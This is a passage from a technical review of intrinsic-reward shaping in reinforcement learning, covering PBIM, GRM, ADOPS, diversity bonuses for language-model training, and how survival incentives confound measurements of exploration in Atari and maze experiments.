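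In the last two settings, agents could not learn the task without a bonus. Those with the ordinary bonus took about ten steps longer to finish it than those with normalised PBIM, which fits the procrastination described at the start. With the largest bonus, agents with normalised PBIM also learned much faster, in 1.26 million training steps instead of 6.07 million. With the smallest, they learned slightly more slowly than agents with the ordinary bonus, in 1.67 million steps instead of 1.46 million.

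The proof also covers PBIM without normalisation, which failed in both harder settings. Preserving the best policy therefore doesn't ensure that an agent will find it. The figures appear to come from one training run per method, spread over 16 parallel copies of the maze, so they give little information about how much the results would vary between runs.

The second test was Cliff Walking, a grid where the agent must walk along a cliff edge to a goal without falling off. Over ten runs, agents with RND or unnormalised PBIM failed to reach the goal, while those with normalised PBIM did as well as agents without a bonus. On a longer cliff of 50 squares, agents with normalised PBIM earned significantly more reward than those without a bonus, but no method learned to reach the goal reliably.

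### The price of a late correction

The size of the final correction depends strongly on episode length. The table assumes γ = 0.99 and an average bonus of 0.1. For normalised PBIM, it also assumes that bonuses vary independently around their average with a standard deviation of 0.05.

| Steps in the episode | Last reward, PBIM with a constant bonus | Standard deviation of the last reward, normalised PBIM |
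|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.95 | 0.16 |
| 100 | −17 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | −229,000 | 8,100 |

At the start of a 1,000-step episode, the reward of −229,000 has a discounted value of about −10. An agent near the end has to learn from the full amount, and a goal reward of 1 is tiny by comparison. Normalising makes the average correction zero but does not remove the variation. These figures are calculated rather than measured, and real bonuses are correlated from one step to the next, which would usually make the variation larger.

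Forbes and colleagues point out that the delay also has a benefit: it keeps the agent from quickly learning that bonuses never affect its total return, so they can still guide its early behaviour. The bonus therefore helps only while the agent's value estimates are wrong. Before an agent has found any task reward, every policy has a total return of zero, so an agent that had fully learned the correction would have no reason to explore. In the easiest DoorKey setting, Forbes and colleagues think the agent may have learned to ignore the bonus before it had solved the maze.

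Their next method, generalised reward matching (GRM), allows earlier corrections. Forbes and colleagues prove that it covers every potential-based shaping reward. Each bonus has to be taken back exactly once, with the right discounting and never before the agent receives it. In one family of GRM rewards, this happens after a fixed delay of D steps:

F′_t = F_t − γ^{−D}F_{t−D}

The first D steps have no correction, and the last step corrects for all the bonuses that remain. A delay of zero removes the bonus, while a delay as long as the episode gives PBIM. With a constant bonus of 0.1, a delay of ten steps and γ = 0.99, the last reward is about −1.06 in any episode longer than ten steps. The drawback is that each bonus can influence the agent for only ten steps before it is corrected.

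GRM prevented agents from settling on a worse policy in DoorKey and Cliff Walking, but these are small environments. In 2025, Forbes and colleagues tested PBIM, GRM and a third method, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), on Montezuma's Revenge, and none of them outperformed RND alone. PIES multiplies the intrinsic return by a factor that falls from 1 to 0 in equal steps, one per episode. It works for episodes of any length, but the agent needs enough training after the factor reaches 0 to unlearn any habits the bonus created.

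That comparison shows a serious limitation of these methods, because hard exploration is the main reason to use a bonus. The comparison doesn't identify the cause, though. The size of the late corrections could explain the result for PBIM, but probably not for GRM with a short delay, and not for PIES, which makes no corrections.

### Correcting only the harmful part

The same 2025 paper proposes action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), which uses its separate value estimates to change a bonus only when it would alter which action is best. For any action that is worse for the task, ADOPS lowers the bonus, if necessary, until

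Q_E + F′ + γV_I(s′) < V_E + V_I

Q_E is the task return after taking the action, V_E is the best possible task return, and V_I is the largest intrinsic return available to an agent that does the task as well as possible. If an action is best for the task, ADOPS raises the bonus, if necessary, until the left side is at least as large as the right.

In the example with an exit worth 1, suppose the bonus is 0.05 per step and γ is 0.99. Leaving now is worth 1.05. Waiting one step and then leaving is worth 1.0395 (0.99 × 1.05) plus the waiting bonus. ADOPS therefore cuts the waiting bonus from 0.05 to just under 0.0105, the difference between 1.05 and 1.0395, so that leaving is slightly better. If the bonus were 0.005 per step, waiting would already be worse, and ADOPS would not change it.

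Under PBIM and GRM, no action can change the expected remaining intrinsic return. ADOPS lets actions change it as long as the ranking of the best actions stays the same, so a bonus can still distinguish between equally good routes. ADOPS doesn't require episodes to end, and the bonus may depend on later actions. It is compatible with the 1999 result because it uses information about the particular environment, namely the values of its actions.

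Forbes and colleagues report that ADOPS outperformed both RND and the earlier methods on Montezuma's Revenge. Its guarantee applies to an ideal version that uses the true values of the best policy. In practice, ADOPS uses the agent's own estimates, which are least accurate early in training. For example, an agent that has never seen a reward cannot tell that a bonus is leading it away from one.

### Diversity bonuses for language models

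Some recent papers use potential-based shaping to justify rewarding language models for varied answers. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, train models on mathematics problems with a method called DIVER. The model writes eight responses to each problem, and DIVER gives each a diversity score d for how much its wording or formulas differ from the others. With d as the potential, the bonus for a whole response of T tokens is

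γᵀd(response) − d(question) = γᵀd(response)

because the question's own score is zero. What remains is exactly the term that the guarantee requires to be zero or independent of the model's actions. The proof in the paper follows the 1999 argument for a process without an end and sets no condition on the final state, so it doesn't cover the training.

Setting the final potential to zero would make the proof valid, but every response would then have a total bonus of zero. The bonus would not affect training, because GRPO, the training algorithm, compares responses only by their total rewards.

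The bonus can change which behaviour is best even at the paper's settings, which limit d to 0.65 and initially multiply it by 0.1. Suppose one way of answering is correct 60 per cent of the time and has a diversity score of 0.1, while another is correct 58 per cent of the time and has a score of 0.65. Ignoring discounting, their average rewards would be 0.61 and 0.645 if every answer received the bonus, so the less accurate one would rank higher. DIVER gives the bonus only to correct answers, but the less accurate one still ranks higher, at 0.618 against 0.606.

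Hu and colleagues' own experiments show the effect. When they rewarded diversity in all responses, the responses became extremely long and test accuracy fell sharply. A length penalty controlled the length but not the loss of accuracy. Rewarding diversity only in correct answers avoided both problems. The final version raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on six mathematics benchmarks to 43.1, compared with 40.7 for a GRPO baseline. The evidence for DIVER comes from this improvement and the limits on the bonus, not from the theorem.

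*Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) presents MultiRole-R1, a method that trains models on questions whose answers can depend on a person's point of view. The paper's proof includes the terminal condition, setting the final potential to zero, and correctly shows that the total diversity reward is the same for every response to a question. But the reward used in training is a diversity score for the finished text, based on features such as vocabulary and sentence length, and it differs between responses.

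The next proof in the same appendix depends on that difference. If the responses in a group are all correct or all wrong, GRPO can learn from them only if something other than correctness distinguishes them. Wang and colleagues argue that diversity does, but it couldn't under the assumptions of the first proof.

GRPO can also magnify small differences in diversity. Suppose two correct responses score 0.9 and 0.8 for diversity, which makes up a tenth of the reward. Their total rewards are 0.99 and 0.98, which GRPO normalises to +1 and −1. Two wrong responses with diversity scores of 0.9 and 0.8 would also get +1 and −1, so the model would learn to prefer the more diverse wrong response.

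Adding MultiRole-R1's diversity reward to otherwise identical training lowered the smallest model's accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points on two of six tests, and raised or barely changed it on the others. It raised a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on all six. The average response shrank from about 850 words to 658, whereas rewarding diversity in all of DIVER's responses had made them longer. Wang and colleagues normalise their diversity score for length, which may explain the difference.

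## How a survival incentive can pass for exploration

A survival incentive can stop an agent from finishing a maze, but in many video games it raises the score. A player who stays alive longer has more time to collect points, so any positive reward that stops at death can teach fairly good play, whether or not it measures novelty. Researchers often train an agent on an exploration bonus alone and then use the game's score to judge how well it explored. A high score may mean that the agent sought out new things, but an agent that only learned to avoid dying can also score well.

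In a game that awards points steadily for as long as play continues, one policy might keep to familiar areas, earn a novelty bonus of 0.08 per step and survive for 500 steps. Another might head for new areas, earn 0.12 per step and die after 100. At γ = 0.99, their episodic returns are 7.9 and 7.6, so training on the bonus favours the cautious policy, although the other finds 50 per cent more novelty per step. The cautious policy also gets the higher score, so a researcher who looks only at scores will conclude that the bonus encouraged exploration.

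### What the done signal gives away

Burda and colleagues argue in their 2018 curiosity study that the done signal can leak information about the true reward and make many Atari games "too simple". In Breakout, a reward of +1 for every step alive and 0 on death is enough for a high score, because the agent can prolong the game only by hitting the ball, which breaks bricks. They add that earlier experiments without extrinsic reward had neglected this problem.

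The done signal must be combined with the sign of the reward to leak the information that the agent should avoid dying. In games where death is the main obstacle to scoring, the agent may not need to know much else.

Burda and colleagues offer the Breakout example as an argument and report no scores for it. The best measurement of the effect comes from imitation learning, where a simulated Hopper robot trained with a constant reward reached about a third of the expert's score.

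### Curiosity without the done signal

Burda and colleagues therefore left out the done signal when they trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated robot tasks, two-player Pong and two versions of a 3D maze. The agents never received the games' points, which were used only for evaluation.

The agent's bonus was its error in predicting features of the next screen. One set, called inverse-dynamics features, came from a network trained to infer the agent's action from the screens before and after it. These features tend to represent the parts of the screen that the agent can affect. Agents using them outscored a randomly acting agent in 75 per cent of the Atari games, compared with 70 per cent for agents using features from an untrained network. The appendix gives about 71 and 67 per cent for most of the training period.

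Random play is a low standard, but it is still a useful comparison in this experiment. Without a done signal, the average level of the bonus doesn't affect which policy is best, so it can't explain why the curious agents beat random play. They must have learned to play from how the bonus varied between screens.

The agents may still have been trying to survive, because death sent them back to a familiar start, which gave them a reason to avoid it. Players also usually have to make progress in a game before they see anything new. Burda and colleagues suggest this as a reason why curiosity so often aligned with the score. Their results support the claim that seeking novelty often leads to points in games made for people. They are weaker evidence of how well the same agents would explore if dying carried no penalty or if seeing new things didn't lead to points.

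To measure how much of the score could come from survival, one would have to train an agent on a constant reward and leave the done signal in. Neither the paper nor its appendix reports this experiment.

#### Pong, Atlantis and the maze

In Pong, an agent can survive longer without scoring more. When the curious agent played against the computer, its games grew longer while its score levelled off. Burda and colleagues conclude that it was maximising the number of times the ball bounced rather than the points it won.

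In another version, curiosity controlled both paddles. The two sides shared the first layers of a network, and the system chose a combination of actions for both. Rallies grew longer until they broke the Atari emulator, which began cycling through background colours at random and stopped responding to the agent's actions.

The sign of the bonus can't have created a survival incentive that explains these rallies, because the algorithm had no done signal, but a familiar restart could still explain them. After a missed ball, the game serves again from a position the agent has seen many times, much as Breakout restores its full wall of bricks. The agent may have kept the ball in play because long rallies were hard to predict, because serves were easy to predict, or both.

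Burda and colleagues found that curious agents could do worse than random ones in some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey. They suggest that either the points had little to do with exploration or the agent explored inefficiently. In Atlantis, the player defends a city and can keep scoring for as long as part of it stands, so a simple survival incentive should help. The poor result is consistent with the removal of that incentive, but doesn't prove that the removal caused it.

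The study's best evidence of exploration comes from the 3D maze, which had nine rooms and a single reward of 1 at the goal, in the room furthest from the start. Agents without curiosity did not find the goal in any trial, while agents with curiosity typically learned to reach it every time. An incentive to stay in the maze would not lead an agent to the goal, and if reaching the goal ended the episode, a bonus that stopped at the end of the episode would have discouraged the agent from going there.

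Burda and colleagues restored the done signal when they added a curiosity bonus to the game's points in five Atari games with rare rewards. The bonus raised the average score in four games, including Gravitar (from 999 to 1,165), and lowered it in Private Eye (from 5,020 to 3,036). With only three runs per game, they saw no large difference overall. Any gains are harder to interpret than those from the main experiment, because a bonus that ends with the game could have helped simply by discouraging death.

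### Rewards that do not measure novelty

Few studies use a constant reward as a control, but Zheng, Oh and Singh did so on 15 Atari games in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018). One agent received the game's points plus a "live bonus", a constant positive reward at every step. Another agent's intrinsic reward came from a second learning process, which adjusted the reward to increase the agent's score. They found that the learned reward could outperform the live bonus.

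Where the learned reward beat the live bonus, it did more than encourage the agent to stay alive. But the learned reward was trained on the score, whereas a novelty bonus is computed without it, so the result doesn't show that novelty would also beat the live bonus. Zheng and colleagues also plotted the best results from a search over the learned reward's settings, which may have favoured it. The experiment is still a useful model, because comparing RND with the same live bonus would require only one more agent per game.

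In *Does Novelty-Based Exploration Maximize Novelty?*, Mahankali, Hong and Agrawal began to doubt the usual explanation of RND after testing it in a small grid with episodes of up to 1,000 steps. RND's bonus should fall as the agent gains experience, but in some places it rose again. The agent also collected little of the bonus. In the thirtieth episode, the agent trained on RND rewards collected 0.19 of them, while a random policy would have collected 10.6. They then replaced novelty with random rewards.

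Their main alternative, random potential functions, uses an untrained network to give every screen a random number Φ. The bonus is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the same form as potential-based shaping, and the program redraws the network's last layer every few updates. The bonus does not depend on how often the agent has seen a screen.

Mahankali and colleagues tested it on 13 Atari games in which RND clearly improves on PPO without a bonus. All the agents also received the game's points. The scores below are scaled so that PPO is 0 and RND is 1. Each is an average of the results from five runs per game, excluding the highest and lowest quarters.

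| Bonus | Overall score |
|---|---|
| RND | 1 |
| Random potentials, redrawn regularly | 0.73 |
| RND error used as a potential | 0.65 |
| Random function of the next screen, never redrawn | 0.45 |
| Random function of the next screen, redrawn regularly | 0.40 |
| Random potentials, never redrawn | 0.37 |
| No bonus (PPO) | 0 |
| Random noise unrelated to the screen | −0.15 |

Random potentials reproduced almost three-quarters of RND's improvement and beat RND in seven of the 13 games. But on Montezuma's Revenge they averaged only 546 points, while RND averaged 2,496 and PPO almost none. Mahankali and colleagues think the constantly changing bonus may have kept the agent from remembering which areas were promising.

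#### Could survival explain these results?

A steady survival incentive probably doesn't explain the results with random potentials. Mahankali and colleagues report that the average bonus was within about 0.00003 of zero in every game. The bonus could still have been positive in some stretches and negative in others, since each redrawing of the network can change its sign. But an agent whose incentive kept switching between surviving and dying would not learn consistently to stay alive.

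The paper does not describe how its code treated the end of an episode. This treatment matters even when the potentials are random, because if the final state keeps its potential, some endings become attractive and others unattractive until the potentials are redrawn. This could add to the random variation that the paper suggests helps the agent explore.

RND's own bonus is never negative, so it can also reward the agent for surviving. The experiment shows that much of RND's improvement is possible without measuring novelty, but not how much of it RND gets from novelty, from survival or from the kind of variation that random potentials provide. The noise control doesn't settle this either, because the noise averaged zero and gave the agent no reason to survive. Mahankali and colleagues briefly discuss constant shifts in reward and argue that these may not fully explain the gains, but did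 not train an agent on a constant bonus.

Using the RND error as a potential comes closer to testing the effect of the survival incentive. The bonuses then nearly cancel over an episode, which removes the survival incentive along with most of the lasting reward for reaching new places. This version kept about two-thirds of RND's improvement in the 13 games. In eight other games, RND does worse than PPO, and the potential-based version had the highest average of all the methods in six of them. In Gopher, PPO averaged 6,047 points, RND 2,902 and the potential-based version 13,654. RND's full bonus therefore helps in some games and hurts in others. Neither effect can be attributed to survival alone, because using the potential also changes the incentive to reach new places.

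Some individual games are more informative, and survival is a poor explanation for the results in Ice Hockey and Skiing. An Ice Hockey match runs against a clock, so the agent can do little to prolong it, yet RND raised the average score from 5.6 to 8.8 and random potentials raised it to 10.6. In Skiing, where a slow descent lowers the score, RND averaged −11,599 compared with PPO's −12,144. That difference is small, but the agent evidently did not linger on the slope to collect bonuses.

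### Lost lives and time limits

Two experiments can use the same bonus and game but give agents very different incentives to survive, depending on when the training program sends a done signal. In many Atari games, the player has several lives. Some programs send the signal after each lost life, even though the game continues, while others send it only at "game over".

Suppose a game has five lives that each last 200 steps, and the agent receives a bonus of 0.1 per step with γ = 0.99. If only "game over" ends the return, losing the first life immediately lowers the return by about 0.003, because the agent still has 800 steps of bonuses ahead. If every lost life ends the return, the same mistake lowers it by about 8.7. With a novelty bonus, the agent would then learn to protect its first life almost as strongly as its last. This prediction rests on arithmetic alone, as no published experiment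 appears to compare the two settings for a novelty bonus. The choice of setting also affects how the agent values the game's points, so a baseline agent without the bonus should use the same one.

Time limits can weaken the survival incentive if the algorithm treats reaching the limit as a death. This lowers the estimated value of continuing, so the agent loses less by actually dying. If an agent can't observe the time and one step in a hundred falls on the limit, the estimated value of a bonus of 0.1 per step drops from 10 to about 5, which roughly halves the survival incentive. The error has less effect on agents that keep dying early, because they rarely reach the limit.

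This mistake was once the default in OpenAI Gym. Pardo and colleagues explain that Gym automatically added a time-limit component that enforced termination in every environment. They had to remove it and modify PPO before their agents could continue estimating value past the limit. According to *Learning to Locomote*, the choice of how to treat time limits is "often overlooked or left undocumented", so a reader of an older paper may not be able to tell which treatment it used.

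Comparisons between methods can also confuse the effect of a bonus with the effect of how its return is calculated. The original RND agents used a non-episodic intrinsic return, which continues past the end of an episode, while DI-engine's version of RND stops the return there. A researcher who compares a new bonus with DI-engine's version may find an improvement that comes from how the methods treat death rather than from the new bonus.

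Using one program for every method avoids that problem but removes only part of the confound. Yuan and colleagues built RLeXplore partly because differences in algorithms, normalisation, networks and environment settings make intrinsic rewards hard to compare. They trained agents without extrinsic reward in Super Mario Bros. and scored them by their return in the game. Rescaling the bonuses to between 0 and 1 improved most of the eight methods.

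That could mean the agents learned more easily from a bonus of stable size. But if the return stops at death, rescaling also keeps the survival incentive from fading, as in DI-engine's experiments. Testing an agent with a constant reward of the same average size would help distinguish these explanations.

### What recent papers disclose

In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) reward an agent for improvements in its predictions. Their bonus is the error expected before the latest update to the prediction model minus the current error, both on a logarithmic scale, so it is negative when the model does worse than expected. Several of the methods they compare it with, including RND, never give a negative bonus. If the return stops at death, the methods therefore differ in how strongly they reward survival as well as in which experiences they reward.

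In the Atari experiments, the new bonus gave the best score in four of six comparisons. Hou and colleagues list the discount factor, learning rate, network layers and many other settings, but not how they treated lost lives, time limits or episode ends. They also report scores without episode lengths, so readers can't tell from the paper whether survival contributed to the differences, though they have released their code.

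The maze experiment by Hou and colleagues is easier to interpret because they counted how many different states the agent visited, and staying alive would not by itself increase that count. Each episode had 50,000 steps, and the maze had 2,176 possible states. With the new bonus, the agent visited an average of 1,348 states across three versions of the maze, about 95 more than with the next best method.

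The methods were also tested in Lava Crossing, a MiniGrid task where touching lava or reaching the goal ends the episode. An agent rewarded only for surviving would avoid both. The new bonus and an older curiosity bonus based on prediction error had similar success rates, although the older one is never negative. The difference in sign therefore had no obvious effect on performance, at least in this task.

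Mohamed and colleagues (2026) likewise use a clearer measure for robots than for games. In their robot experiments, which have fixed-length episodes, they count the distinct positions that the robot or a cube it moves has reached. In Craftax-Classic, they add up the success rates for different achievements. All the agents there used the same version of PPO and the same basic settings, which removes many other differences between methods.

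An agent that lives longer in Craftax-Classic has more time to unlock achievements. Mohamed and colleagues compare their bonus with three others and with random actions, but not with a constant reward, which would give the agent only a reason to stay alive. The comparison with random actions shows that their agent learned something useful, but not whether a reason to stay alive would have been enough for it to learn much of the same behavior.

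### Controls that separate survival from exploration

Each of the following controls removes or reveals a different part of the confound.

| Control | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An agent with a constant positive reward and the same episode ends | Survival alone as the reason for a higher score, if the novelty agent does better | Whether the constant was the right size |
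| Fixed-length episodes | An incentive to change the episode's length because of the reward's sign | Whether the agent avoids or seeks what follows a death within the episode |
| No done signal for the bonus | An effect of the bonus's average level | Whether a familiar restart deters death |
| Reported episode lengths | An unnoticed difference in survival | Why one agent lived longer |
| Tasks where success ends the episode | Survival as an explanation for success | Whether a failure came from poor exploration or from avoiding the end |

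The constant reward is the most direct control, but its size should match the novelty bonus throughout training. If the bonus fades from 0.1 to 0.01, a constant of 0.1 gives the comparison agent too strong an incentive to survive late in training. A closer control would give every step the average novelty bonus from the same stage of training. Shuffling the bonuses among steps would preserve both their average and their variation while removing their connection to what the agent saw. The experiments above used neither of these controls.

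Adding a constant to the reward can affect learning even when episodes never end. Mahankali and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that shifting rewards down increases exploration and shifting them up reduces it. One likely reason is that value estimates usually start near zero, so untried actions look promising when every reward is negative. Running the constant-reward agent with and without a done signal would show how much of its behaviour depends on the end of the episode.

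Even without the done signal, an agent still has an incentive to avoid dying if death sends it back to the beginning. A designer can reduce this incentive by having the simulator return the agent to a point just before its death, so that it loses almost none of its access to new areas. If the agent still scores well under this rule, avoiding a return to the beginning does not explain its score. The score may still depend on staying alive, so the researcher also needs another measure.

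Episode lengths make such measures easier to interpret. An agent that finds 12 rooms in an episode of 3,000 steps has found them more slowly than one that finds 8 in an episode of 1,000. A fairer comparison counts the rooms each agent finds in the same total number of steps, over as many episodes as necessary. Burda and colleagues published episode lengths for eight Atari games and Super Mario Bros., and from these they could tell that the Pong agent was prolonging games instead of winning them.

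It is best to test a bonus both on tasks where success ends the episode and on tasks where success prolongs it, as in the two EarlyTerm environments from imitation learning. A bonus that works in both kinds of task must provide some useful guidance beyond its sign, whereas one that works only when success means surviving may do so just because it is positive and therefore rewards every extra step.

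Even an agent that passes all these tests may be gathering little information. Viteri and colleagues show this with a machine that never stops, so survival plays no part. The machine has an alarm that may ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. At the start, the agent can choose to inspect the machine or play with it. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off a display. Playing keeps the display on, producing random colours and digits. The agent can hear the alarm either way.

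A bonus for rarely seen observations favours the display. In the version that Viteri and colleagues analysed, every best policy skips inspection if the agent adds up its bonuses over at least 64 steps. They propose judging exploration by whether the data from one policy could substitute for the data from another. After inspecting, an agent can still simulate the display, because it already knows the rule that generates the colours and digits. If it plays instead, it can't infer the answer it skipped from the alarm's silence, however long, because the alarm might still ring later.
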